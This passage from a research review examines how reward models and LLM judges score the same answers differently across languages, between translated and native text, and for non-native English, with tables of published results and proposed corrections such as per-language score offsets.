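These figures cannot show a preference for translated text, however large the drop. Wu and colleagues translated the prompt and both answers, so any fixed bonus or penalty for translated wording cancels out, as it does in the multilingual benchmarks. They also compared raw scores before and after each change, and many differed a lot. But the prompt had changed too, and Bradley–Terry training lets the level of scores vary from prompt to prompt, so a higher score after back-translation could come from the new prompt, the new answer or both.

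*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) repeats the test on reward models built from Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 to compare training methods. It uses the same benchmark, so it has the same limitation.

Wu and colleagues also tried to make reward models less sensitive to wording. They paraphrased each answer y in a set of human-rated answers to get a second version ỹ, and trained a model to minimise

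(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where s is the human rating and α, which they set to 10, controls the strength of the second term. Suppose the rating is 3.2 and the model gives the original 3.0 and the paraphrase 2.6. The first term is only 0.04, but the second is 10 × 0.16 = 1.6, so training mostly pulls the two scores together.

On chat questions, this roughly halved the average loss of accuracy across all the changes, from 15.3 to 7.9 points, even though the model had trained only on paraphrases. Adding the paraphrases to the training data with the same ratings helped less, leaving a loss of 12.2 points. The more effective method also slightly lowered accuracy on the original chat questions, from 93.6 to 90.5 percent.

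Replacing the paraphrases with back-translations would directly train a reward model not to give translated text a bonus. It would also train the model to ignore clumsy wording that native readers dislike, since the second term counts every difference between the two versions as an error. To avoid this, a developer would have to use only back-translations already known to read as well as the originals.

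None of these studies gives a scalar reward model a native answer and a translated answer to the same unchanged prompt. The experiment would take little work in English, where a researcher could restore the original prompts in *reWordBench* and compare the scores of the original and back-translated answers. For Hindi or Yoruba, someone would first have to build matched pairs like those proposed in the previous section. Zhou and colleagues tested four scalar reward models on translated text, but they compared scores between languages rather than between native and translated text in the same language.

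## Does the same answer get a different score in another language?

The same answer usually gets a different score in another language. Zhou and colleagues gave eight evaluator models the same questions and answers in 23 languages, and all eight scored some languages higher than others. The higher scores mostly went to languages with less text on the web. The researchers link this to the models' uncertainty about the text, which a later section discusses.

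### Parallel answers in 23 languages

The texts come from RewardBench and its translations in M-RewardBench. Four reward models and four LLM judges scored 100 answers per language in each of four categories: chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning. The reward models have 7 to 27 billion parameters and build on Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The judges, which rate answers from 1 to 5, are Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B. Only M-Prometheus was trained specifically to evaluate text in many languages.

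Zhou and colleagues used only the rejected answer from each pair, because good answers tend to score near the top of the scale, where differences between languages are hard to see.

The table gives average scores for ten of the languages. Each reward model has its own scale, so Zhou and colleagues normalised the scores before averaging them. Only the differences between scores in the right-hand column are meaningful.

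| | Judges (1 to 5) | Reward models (normalised) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | 0.22 |
| Ukrainian | 3.37 | 0.21 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The judges rated Hindi answers half a point above Italian ones with the same content. The reward models tended to give higher average scores to languages that make up a smaller share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages (the rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The judges showed the same tendency, but more weakly.

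The "lower-resource" languages here are lower-resource only relative to the others in the study. The standard classification that Zhou and colleagues cite places all 23 languages in its high or middle classes, so we can infer little from these results about languages such as Yoruba or Khmer.

English has the lowest average across the reward models, but only one of the four, Skywork-Llama, scores it lowest. The other three give their lowest averages to French, Chinese and Indonesian, and Skywork-Gemma scores reasoning answers highest in English. M-Prometheus gives English its fourth-highest average. Evaluators from different model families often rank the languages differently, and for some pairs of evaluators the correlation is close to zero.

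Zhou and colleagues later repeated the test with two more judges, on the safety and harder chat questions. For GPT-4.1-mini, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages was 0.63 points on safety and 0.55 on chat. For Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers, the gaps were 1.28 and 0.71. Hindi, Hebrew and Greek again scored among the highest, and English and French among the lowest. Both judges are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, although Zhou and colleagues call them frontier judges. The results may not predict how the strongest models would score.

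### One cut-off for every language

If a developer used Skywork-Llama to keep only the answers that score above the median of the whole multilingual collection, 23 percent of the English answers to the safety questions would pass, compared with 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones. The 100 answers are the same in both languages, so at least 44 of them would fail in English and pass in Ukrainian. These are the worse answers from their pairs, and many comply with a harmful request, so the filter would protect Ukrainian speakers less than English speakers.

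Pairwise accuracy can miss a shift in scores between languages. Skywork-Llama ranks 93 percent of the English safety pairs correctly and 87 percent of the Ukrainian ones, which suggests that it is slightly less reliable in Ukrainian. But accuracy depends only on which answer in a pair scores higher, so it stays the same when both scores rise by the same amount, even if many bad answers then pass a score cutoff.

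Averaged over the four reward models, the gap in acceptance between the most and least favoured languages was 20.1 percentage points for reasoning, 33.8 for chat, 36.9 for safety and 43.0 for the harder chat questions. Reasoning may have the smallest gap because much of it is code and formulas, which look alike in every language.

These gaps are large even though language accounts for little of the variation in scores. Within each category, it accounts for between 0.7 and 5.5 percent of the variance for three of the reward models, and between 4 and 16.5 percent for Skywork-Llama. The gaps can still be large because a small shift in scores moves many answers across a cut-off in the middle of the distribution. Suppose scores in two languages follow bell curves of equal width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. Language then accounts for about 6 percent of the variance, but 40 percent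 of answers in one language and 60 percent in the other pass a cut-off halfway between the two averages.

A real safety filter would probably use a stricter cut-off than the median. If the cut-off in this example is set two standard deviations above the lower-scoring language's average, about 2 percent of answers pass in that language and 7 percent in the other. The gap shrinks from 20 points to less than 5, but a bad answer is now three times as likely to pass in the favoured language.

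Pairwise accuracy varies more across languages than Zhou and colleagues suggest when they call it high and stable. Only one of their eight evaluators averages above 90 percent, and the accuracy of the reward model URM-Llama on chat pairs falls from 97 percent in English to 56 percent in Hebrew. Accuracy reveals the problem in cases like that. Better evidence that scores can shift without accuracy showing it comes from evaluators that rank answers about equally well in two languages. BTRM-Qwen, for example, ranks 98 percent of English chat pairs and 97 percent of Arabic ones correctly, but its normalised average score for the rejected answers is 0.58 in English and 1.21 in Arabic.

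### Language or translation?

English is the only language in the study with original texts, whether professionals translated the rest, as Zhou and colleagues write, or Google Translate did, as Gureja and colleagues report. The difference between a Hindi score and an English score therefore combines two effects:

score(Hindi) − score(English) = L + T,

where L is the effect of the language and T is the effect of translation. The experiment measures only the sum.

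Comparisons between two translated languages are safer. The same system translated the Hindi and Italian texts, so a general preference for translated text cannot explain the half-point gap between their scores, although a difference in translation quality could.

The judges give original English an average score of 3.25, about the same as translations into similar languages such as German (3.25), Spanish (3.24) and French (3.23). If they gave translated text a large bonus, English should score well below these languages. The reward models do score English below French on average, but Skywork-Llama accounts for that difference, and the other three score the two languages equally on average. A large translation bonus therefore seems unlikely for most of these evaluators, although they might also favour English, which would hide the bonus.

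Translating in both directions would help separate the effects. A researcher could collect original Hindi answers, translate them into English, and score both versions. The Hindi score minus the English score would then be L − T, assuming translation has the same effect in both directions. If Hindi scored 0.5 higher in the existing data and 0.3 higher in the new data, L would be 0.4 and T would be 0.1.

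Zhou and colleagues also translated the judges' grading prompt into each language, so a Hindi answer came with Hindi instructions. Some of the shift in the judges' scores could come from the Hindi wording of "an absolute quality score from 1 to 5" rather than from the answer. The reward models received no grading instructions, so this problem does not affect them.

### Studies that find lower scores

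Other researchers have found that evaluators give lower scores to low-resource languages. Much of the disagreement may come from which answers they tested. In the language-consistency test of Son and colleagues, bad answers scored higher in low-resource languages, while good answers scored lower. Zhou and colleagues scored only rejected answers, so they could not have seen the drop for good ones.

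The invented scores below show why this matters.

| | English | Other language, scores shifted up | Other language, scores squeezed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Bad answer | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The bad answer gains one point in both cases. If all the scores shift up, the evaluator is lenient towards everything in that language. If the scores move closer together, it distinguishes good answers from bad ones less well, and good answers lose points.

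Both studies show some evidence of squeezing. They share a reward model, Skywork-Llama, and Son and colleagues found that its scores for good and bad answers moved closer together as resource level fell. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the reward models' scores vary most in English, with a standard deviation of 5.92, and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, at about 4.70. But Son and colleagues covered 122 languages, many with far less text than any of the 23, so squeezing may be stronger in their data. Scoring the chosen answers in M-RewardBench would show how much of the effect is a true shift.

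Written feedback that Son and colleagues collected from the judge Prometheus 2 8x7B suggests one way that scores for good and bad answers move closer together in other languages. The judge gave a sound reading test 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, where it wrote that the question was unrelated to the passage. It gave a scrambled test 1 in English but 5 in Amharic, where it praised the passage for supporting the question. A judge that makes both kinds of mistake will give good and bad answers similar average scores.

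Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five judges assess parallel answers from five tasks, covering 25 languages in total. All the answers were correct, and the judges' instructions were always in English. Each judge's verdicts showed low agreement across languages. Fu and Liu report an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, but the figures in their main table average lower, at 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Agreement with the English verdicts was generally higher for European languages than for low-resource ones such as Telugu.

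A low kappa can exaggerate the problem when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In one question-answering task, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly accepted 97.7 percent of the answers, but its kappa was 0.14. With so many positive verdicts, two languages would agree about 95 percent of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.14 corresponds to about 96 percent agreement, so the judge's few mistakes fell on different questions in different languages. Kappa also cannot show which languages a judge favours.

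*MuRating* (2025) tested a different use of pointwise scores, selecting text to train language models. It had GPT-4o rate parallel texts from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore the language. The ratings were fairly stable for very good and very bad texts but varied considerably between 3 and 6. Pairwise comparisons were more consistent. If the same pattern holds for chatbot answers, a cut-off in the middle of the scale is the riskiest choice.

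### When only the answer changes language

In all the studies so far, the question or context changes language along with the answer. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a separate group, Zhou, Luo and colleagues, had seven judges choose between an English answer and one in another language. The questions came from a multiple-choice exam with professional translations into 14 languages, and each pair had one correct answer and one wrong one. A judge favours English if it chooses correctly more often when the correct answer is in English.

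Most judges tended to favour English answers when the question was in English. This is partly reasonable, since a person who asks in English usually wants an English reply. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya Expanse 32B still nearly always favoured English, while M-Prometheus nearly always favoured the language of the question.

Scalar reward models can also favour English in this kind of test. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* kept each prompt fixed and scored translations of the answer into ten languages. The reward models that did best on its cultural questions generally gave the translations more similar scores, while two others favoured English.

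These results are compatible with higher scores for Hindi in parallel data. An evaluator could add two points to every answer to a Hindi question and still score an English answer to that question above a Hindi one, because adding the same amount to every answer doesn't change their ranking. The added points distort filters that compare scores across prompts, while the higher ranking of English answers affects the language in which a policy model learns to reply.

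A newer reward model shows smaller differences, though under easier conditions. *CroCo* used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to score answers that a language model wrote in English and six other European languages. The average scores differed by at most about 0.9 points, compared with a standard deviation of about 6 within each language. If the scores in each language were normally distributed with the same spread, a cut-off at the median would accept about 6 percentage points more answers in the highest-scoring language than in the lowest. But the answers were not translations of one another, so the model could have favored a language whose answers were worse, which would hide the bias in the averages. The seven languages also included none of those that the earlier reward models scored highest.

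### Correcting each language's scores

The simplest remedy is to measure each language's offset and subtract it. Zhou and colleagues calculate

b(ℓ) = average score in language ℓ − average score in all languages,

and subtract b(ℓ) from every score in that language. If Hindi answers average 1.2 points above the overall mean, each one loses 1.2 points. Raising the cut-off for Hindi by 1.2 would have the same effect.

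Applying the offsets reduced the acceptance gap by an average of 60.9 percent across the four reward models and four categories. The average gap fell from 33.4 to 11.6 points. The improvement would probably be smaller on new answers, because Zhou and colleagues estimated and tested the offsets on the same ones. But part of the remaining gap may be noise. With 100 answers per language, the highest and lowest of 23 acceptance rates will differ by several points even if the evaluator treats every language alike.

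An offset also cannot correct differences in spread. If English and Persian scores both averaged zero after the correction, with standard deviations of 5.92 and 4.69, a cut-off of 6 would accept about 16 percent of English answers but 10 percent of Persian ones. Dividing each language's scores by their standard deviation would fix this. But some answers gain or lose points when the language changes, and no adjustment to a whole language can correct that. These answer-specific effects account for 18.8 percent of the variance that remains after the correction, though some may come from mistranslations.

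The offset must also come from answers of equal quality. If a chatbot writes worse answers in Hindi than in English, subtracting the average score of its Hindi answers would hide the difference. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski saw a similar effect when they removed each prompt's average level. Parallel translations avoid this problem, but their offset again combines the effects of language and translation. In the earlier example, where 0.4 of the Hindi offset came from the language and 0.1 from translation, subtracting the full 0.5 would penalise native Hindi writing by 0.1. The correction also depends on identifying each answer's language correctly, which can fail on text that mixes languages.

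## What happens when reward models are trained and tested on translated data?

A reward model trained on machine-translated preference data is most accurate when the same system translated the test data. Translation can also erase part of the difference between a good answer and a bad one, which lowers accuracy whichever system translated the training data. Each test question and all its answers went through the same translator, so neither finding shows that reward models favor translated answers.

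### Why most of the data is translated

A language model can learn Japanese from any Japanese text, but preference data requires people who read Japanese to compare answers. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) adds that developers should ideally collect new ratings from time to time, because training tends to exploit the flaws of a reward model built on old ratings.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares nine general-purpose preference datasets, including its own. Only that dataset and Open Assistant include languages other than English. The HelpSteer3-Preference dataset has 40,476 pairs, of which 8,063 are in 13 other languages. Of those 8,063 pairs, 30 percent are in Chinese and 2 percent (about 170 pairs) are in Indonesian. None are in Hindi, Arabic or any African language. The MENLO dataset of Whitehouse and colleagues covers many more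 languages, but averages only 137 pairs per variety.

Most developers translate English data for training, and even test sets are often translations. Good native test data is hard to obtain, so *Relic* (2025), a study of reward models in Indian languages, machine-translated three English preference datasets and checked the results by hand.

### How translation damages a preference pair

A translated pair is useful only if the chosen answer is still the better one. Suppose a user asks for a polite note declining an invitation. The chosen answer is courteous, and the rejected one is "Can't come, whatever." A translation system that writes polite Japanese by default may turn both into courteous notes. Each translation reads well, but a reward model can learn nothing useful from a label that marks one of two similar notes as worse.

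In 2026, the Japanese company Preferred Networks built a Japanese reward model almost entirely from English data. Yang's *Building a Strong Japanese Reward Model on PLaMo* describes the team's first attempt, which translated the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer separately. When translating a rejected answer alone, the translator tended to fix the faults that had made the answer worse. It also made mistakes that were hard to notice in fluent text, such as translating "bastard" in "bastard princess" as わがまま ("selfish") in one place and バスター ("buster") in another.

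The team then had the translator work on the prompt and all the answers together, and "bastard" became 私生児 ("illegitimate child") throughout. To measure the effect, they translated the same RewardBench 2 items both ways and tested five reward models that had trained on neither translation. All five scored higher on the items translated as a whole, by about three points on average.

Familiarity with a translation cannot explain this gain, so translating the answers separately probably lost information about which was better. But higher accuracy doesn't prove that the new translation was more faithful, because a translator that sees a good and a bad answer side by side could exaggerate the difference between them. Yang does not report having bilingual readers check the translations.

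A weaker translator has a similar effect. Gureja and colleagues found that accuracy on M-RewardBench was 1 to 3 points higher with Google Translate than with NLLB, the weaker system. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, scored 83.5 percent with Google's translations and 81.2 percent with NLLB's. The comparison had no human translations, so it doesn't measure how much even a good machine translation lowers accuracy.

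Developers could instead train a reward model in English and translate each answer into English before scoring it. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) tested this with the implicit reward of a DPO model. Policy models trained on these scores got worse in every language except English. The researchers suspect that translation distorted the meaning of the answers.

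### Each model does best on its own translator's test

Preferred Networks made three Japanese versions of RewardBench 2, one each with Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3-235B and its own translation model, plamo-translate. It discarded a fourth version because the text included the translator's reasoning. It also trained three reward models from the same 31-billion-parameter PLaMo model, each on preference data translated by a different one of these translators.

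Each reward model scored highest on the test set translated by the same system as its training data. The model trained on Gemma's translations scored 85.5 on Gemma's version of the test set and 72.1 on plamo-translate's.

That drop of 13.4 points is weak evidence by itself, because plamo-translate may have produced a worse test set. But a worse test set should lower every model's score, and the plamo-trained model did best on the same test set where the Gemma-trained model's score dropped. This contrast is stronger evidence that it matters whether the same translator produced the training and test data.

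The pattern also gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Write the accuracy of a model trained on translator i and tested on translator j as

A(i, j) = a_i + e_j + m·[i = j].

Here a_i is the model's general skill, e_j is how easy the test set is, and m is the gain from a match. The bracket is 1 if the translators are the same and 0 otherwise. For the Gemma-trained model, the drop is

(e_Gemma − e_plamo) + m = 13.4.

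The plamo-trained model scored higher on plamo-translate's version than on Gemma's, so m must be larger than e_Gemma − e_plamo. If the gain is about the same for both models, m is more than 6.7 points, which is half of 13.4.

This is a company's account of its own model, and the company also makes one of the translators. Yang doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs. If each model's best test set were random, all three would match their translators about 1 time in 27, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

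Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a similar effect in models that solve problems rather than score answers. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek and tested it on school mathematics. People translated 250 of the questions, and a commercial language model translated the rest. Models from the same family as the commercial model wrote most of the Greek reasoning used for training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

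| | Human-translated questions | Machine-translated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.6 | 90.7 |
| Trained on 15,607 reasoning examples | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Trained on 59,107 reasoning examples | 93.6 | 95.3 |
| Trained on the 59,107, then on a mix with ordinary conversations | 87.6 | 90.4 |

Judged on the machine translations alone, two of the three fine-tuned models appear to have improved by more than 4 points, but the human translations show that none of them had. The Japanese experiment has no human translations as a control. However, the Greek experiment used only one machine translator, so fine-tuning may have made the models better at reading awkward Greek in general.

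The match may matter more in languages with less training text than Japanese. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) studies language models that write and grade their own translation tests. It reports that each model's writing is most distinctive in low-resource languages, where the model uses a narrow set of patterns.

### Familiarity or taste?

Yang's explanation is that a reward model learns its translator's style during training and rewards that style again in the test. This could mean that the model gives a higher score to anything in the familiar style, or that it is better at telling good answers from bad ones when they are in that style.

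A general preference for a translation style cannot produce the crossed pattern, because a bonus shared by all the answers to a question doesn't change their ranking. The higher accuracy must come mainly from better discrimination between answers. For example, a translator may nearly always render "it depends" with the same Japanese phrase. A reward model trained on that translator's output can learn what the phrase suggests about an answer, but this helps less when another translator chooses different words. The Greek results support this explanation, because those models scored no answers and so could not reward a style.

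Reward models may still favour certain words. Wu and colleagues trained reward models on human ratings of summaries in six languages, then tried to predict each model's scores from the words in a summary, ignoring their order. Word choice explained 65 percent of the variation when a model scored the language it had trained on, and 63 percent when it scored another language. The difference is small, but we would expect it if reward models learn to favour particular words in their training language. A reward model trained on translations could learn to favour the translator's words in the same way.

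Preferred Networks could use its three existing translations to test whether a reward model gives higher scores to text from the translator used for its training data. For the Gemma-trained model, it could pair good answers from Gemma's translation with bad ones from plamo-translate's, then do the reverse. Each pair has one answer in the familiar style, so familiarity should improve the model's accuracy about equally in both setups. If the model ranks more pairs correctly when the good answer comes from Gemma, it may be biased toward Gemma's Japanese, or Gemma may have translated the answers better. Repeating the test with the plamo-trained model would show which, because a bias toward its own translator would shift its results toward plamo-translate.

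### Averaging over translators

To address this, Yang averages each model's accuracy over the three Japanese test sets. The company's final model averaged 82.9. NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 82.6, which Yang treats as a tie, and the best open model from the Skywork family scored 77.9.

The final model has a home advantage on this average, although Yang writes that no model does. It was trained on Japanese from plamo-translate, which also produced one of the three test sets, so it keeps a third of the gain from matching the training and test translators. The NVIDIA and Skywork models were trained on none of the three translations and get no such gain. If matching is worth 6.7 points, the advantage is about 2.2 points, which is more than the final model's lead over NVIDIA's model but less than half its lead over Skywork's. Averaging over only the Gemma and Qwen versions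 would remove the advantage.

The average is fairer for comparing the three models that were each trained on a different translator's output, since each has one matching test set. But it still measures only how well they judge machine-translated Japanese. Testing how they judge native Japanese would require answers written in Japanese and ranked by Japanese readers.

### Do reward models need training data in the target language?

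Preferred Networks also compared three training sets made from the same preference pairs: the English originals, their Japanese translations by plamo-translate, and both together. On the English test, the model trained on English scored 81.0 and the one trained on Japanese scored 73.4. The Japanese-trained model did no better than the English-trained one on the average of the Japanese test sets, even though plamo-translate had also translated one of those sets.

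Training on both languages worked best in Japanese and kept nearly all the accuracy in English. Some of the Japanese improvement could again come from the matching test set. The mixed training set was also twice as large, but size alone probably doesn't explain the result, because adding data from more sources eventually lowered accuracy.

English preference data can help a reward model score Japanese answers because the model usually starts as a language model that can already process many languages. Preference training teaches it what makes an answer good, and much of that carries over to Japanese.

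In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on about 86,000 English pairs or on machine translations of the same pairs, then tested them on translations of RewardBench into four languages. The table shows how many points higher the English-trained model scored than the one trained on translations into the test language.

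| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 | +2.6 | −0.9 |
| Italian | +6.0 | +3.2 | +0.9 |
| Korean | +4.3 | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| Chinese | +4.6 | +2.8 | +1.1 |

English training has a clear advantage in the small models, but most of it disappears in the 7-billion-parameter model. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On Chinese chat questions, the English-trained Llama model scored 54.7 percent, 14 points below the Chinese-trained one. On Chinese reasoning questions, it scored 79.3 percent, while the Chinese-trained model scored 52.6 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

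Damaged training data cannot fully explain that failure, because the same Chinese-trained model scored 86.6 percent on the reasoning questions in English. It had learned something about judging reasoning but couldn't apply it in Chinese. Hong and colleagues argue that training on English disturbs a model's internal representations the least. Alternatively, translation may have altered code and formulas in ways that taught the model a misleading cue, which reappeared in the Chinese test. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

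Wu and colleagues compared the same two strategies using a summarisation system. A reward model picked the best of several summaries, and an LLM judge compared that summary with the system's ordinary output. The judge preferred the selected summary 58.8 percent of the time when the reward model was trained in a different language, averaged over 30 language combinations, and 57.5 percent of the time when it was trained on machine translations of the same ratings.

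A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained on human ratings in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that the language mismatch protects against over-optimisation. If a Spanish reward model overvalues certain Spanish words, a system that writes Spanish can raise its score by using them, but one that writes Turkish rarely produces those words.

English training data alone is not always enough, though. Anugraha and colleagues found that judges trained only on English scored highest on the English RewardBench but lower than multilingually trained judges on M-RewardBench, MM-Eval and IndoPref.

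Training a reward model on other languages doesn't necessarily make it worse at judging English. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on their 8,063 non-English pairs of answers and another on their English data. Language models had generated the non-English answers to users' own prompts, and fluent speakers had ranked them. On RM-Bench, an English test, the model trained on non-English pairs scored 82.4 percent and the English-trained model scored 79.9 percent. On JudgeBench, also in English, the model trained on non-English pairs scored lower, with 69.4 percent compared to 73.7 percent.

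This result is weak evidence that translation caused some of the loss of English accuracy in the Japanese experiment, but the two projects used different data and starting models. The annotators may also matter, because different companies supplied them for the English and non-English pairs. The English-trained model had a much stronger bias toward long answers, which explains a good part of its lower score on RM-Bench.

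### Native against translated training data

Pombal and colleagues compared translated training data with data written directly in each language. They started with an LLM judge trained on English feedback and added 60,000 examples in French, Portuguese and Chinese. In one version, a translation model produced these examples from the English data. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote new ones in each language. They call the newly written set "natively multilingual", but no native speakers wrote it, and it may show the influence of English too.

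The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent on two benchmarks. The last column shows how often the answers the judges picked from 30 candidates beat a model's ordinary answers. A score of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Data added to the English set | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | Picking answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 78.2 | 61.4 |
| Translated | 62.8 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Written in each language | 64.8 | 76.9 | 68.7 |

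Training on translated data gave better results than training on directly written data only on M-RewardBench, which is itself a translation. Someone who used only that benchmark would choose the wrong training data for the other two tasks. Different systems translated the training data and the benchmark, so if training on translated text helped because the benchmark was also translated, the benefit would have to come from features that translations share. But the 1.4-point gap could have other causes, because the translated data hardly improved on English data alone on M-RewardBench, and the translated and directly written training sets contained different questions and answers.

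*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) controlled the content better. Its models decided whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained them on English originals, back-translated English, or translations into Spanish or Finnish. They commissioned a new test set in Spanish and had professionals translate it into English. On the Spanish originals, one multilingual model scored 81.0 percent after training on the English originals and between 80.8 and 81.4 percent after training on translations. On the English translations of the same items, training on translated data raised its score from 77.5 percent to between 78.3 and 78.8 percent.

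The benefit of training on translated data was small, and it was clear only when the test data was also translated. Artetxe and colleagues attribute part of it to translating the two sentences in each example separately, which leaves them with fewer words in common. Models trained on original text rely too heavily on shared words, and translated training data reduces this reliance. Translating the parts of a preference pair separately could also change such cues, even when every sentence is translated accurately.

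Native data can also contain knowledge that translated English data lacks, such as how a local school system works. In *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) separated this advantage from the effect of wording by training chat models, not reward models, on three kinds of Russian and Chinese data: native examples, the same examples translated into English and back, and examples translated from English originals. The back-translated examples worked better than those translated from English, even though they had been translated twice. Missing local knowledge may therefore do more harm than awkward wording. Back-translating native preference pairs would show how much of their value to a reward model comes from wording and how much from content.

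## Is non-native or non-standard English scored lower?

LLM judges often give lower scores to English with learners' mistakes or unidiomatic phrasing, even when they are told to ignore language. The difference mostly disappears when second-language writing contains no errors. No published study seems to have compared reward models' scores for learners' answers with their scores for corrected versions of the same answers. The closest evidence is about native speakers' dialects, and it is less consistent than the main results suggest.

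### The same answer with learner phrasing

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three altered versions of each answer, one with grammar and spelling mistakes, one in informal language, and one with non-native phrasing, such as "2x is becoming 8". Two LLM judges graded every version from 1 to 10, with instructions to assess only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

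The table shows how many points the essays lost on average.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Because the instructions excluded language from the grade, these losses are mistakes by the judges, provided that the content really stayed the same.

Qwen penalized non-native phrasing almost uniformly. The judges gave whole-number grades, and the average loss of 0.90 points was 2.92 times the standard deviation of the losses. We would see this ratio if 18 of the 20 essays lost exactly one point and the other two lost nothing.

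Losses in mathematics and programming were small. Only one of the twelve comparisons was statistically significant, a loss of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in Qwen's mathematics grades. With twelve comparisons, the chance of getting at least one result this strong by luck is about one in five. A judge can check that x = 4 however the student explains it, but the quality of an argument is harder to separate from its wording.

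That difficulty also affects the experiment, because no outside readers checked that the rewriting preserved the arguments, and turning a careful argument into slang can easily remove a qualification. Adding a few grammar mistakes is less likely to do this, and those essays lost the fewest points. The essay results also come from only 20 prompts and from answers that Jadhav and colleagues wrote themselves, so real students could lose more or fewer points.

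### Correct but non-native writing

Many second-language writers make few mistakes but use a narrower range of words and sentence structures. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, test whether LLM judges penalise this. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in both a native-like and a non-native-like style. Both styles are grammatical. For example, a task that "is no straightforward matter" in the native-like version "is difficult" in the non-native-like one. The researchers also made confident and hesitant versions of each paper.

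Six LLM judges then reviewed the papers one at a time and rated them from 1 to 10. The table gives the percentage of papers for which each version got the higher rating. The rest were ties.

| | Native higher | Non-native higher | Confident higher | Hesitant higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 21 | 40 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33 | 32 | 36 | 27 |
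| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 19 | 52 | 9 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 19 | 17 | 36 | 10 |
| GLM 4.7 | 37 | 34 | 55 | 19 |

The average ratings of the native and non-native versions differ by at most about 0.1 points, and none of the differences is statistically significant. All six judges significantly favoured the confident versions.

The judges could detect the difference between native and non-native style. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of them to give substantial weight to linguistic style, all three clearly favoured the native versions. GPT-5.5, for example, gave the native version the higher rating 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. Without that instruction, style had little effect on their ratings.

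However, the rewriting was mild, leaving 57 to 80 percent of the sentences unchanged, depending on the style. The native versions also had more hedges such as "may" and "appears" (2.3 per 1,000 words, against 1.5 in the non-native versions). Adding hedges to the confident papers lowered the ratings from all three judges that scored the resulting hesitant versions, so the extra hedges could hide a slight preference for native style. The effect is probably small, because the hesitant versions had far more hedges (13.6 per 1,000 words).

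GPT-5.5 may be an exception. If a rating above 4.5 counts as acceptance, GPT-5.5 accepted only the native version of 6.2 percent of the papers and only the non-native version of 3.0 percent. This difference could be due to chance, since the study made many comparisons. But a preference too small to change the average rating noticeably could still affect papers near the cut-off.

Human reviewers may also score non-native English lower. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment that found preliminary evidence that reviewers gave lower ratings to abstracts in non-native-like English, even though the scientific content was identical.

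In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that seven detectors of AI-written text wrongly flagged more than half of a set of fluent essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but rarely flagged essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors flag predictable text, and the TOEFL essays used a limited range of common words. Researchers at ETS, the organisation that runs the TOEFL, later trained their own detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and found no bias against non-native writers. The bias therefore depends on how developers build the detector. Detectors don't score quality, so these results don't show how a reward model would rate the same essays.

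### Essays by real learners

LLM judges without special training tend to score learners' essays well below human ratings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests several judges on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners that humans rated separately on qualities such as cohesion, vocabulary and grammar. For three of the judges, the table shows the percentage of ratings that exactly match the human label. The last row gives the same figure for a human rater.

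| | Cohesion | Vocabulary | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 39.9 | 29.5 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek | 35.8 | 9.7 | 3.5 |
| Luna | 44.6 | 12.0 | 1.6 |
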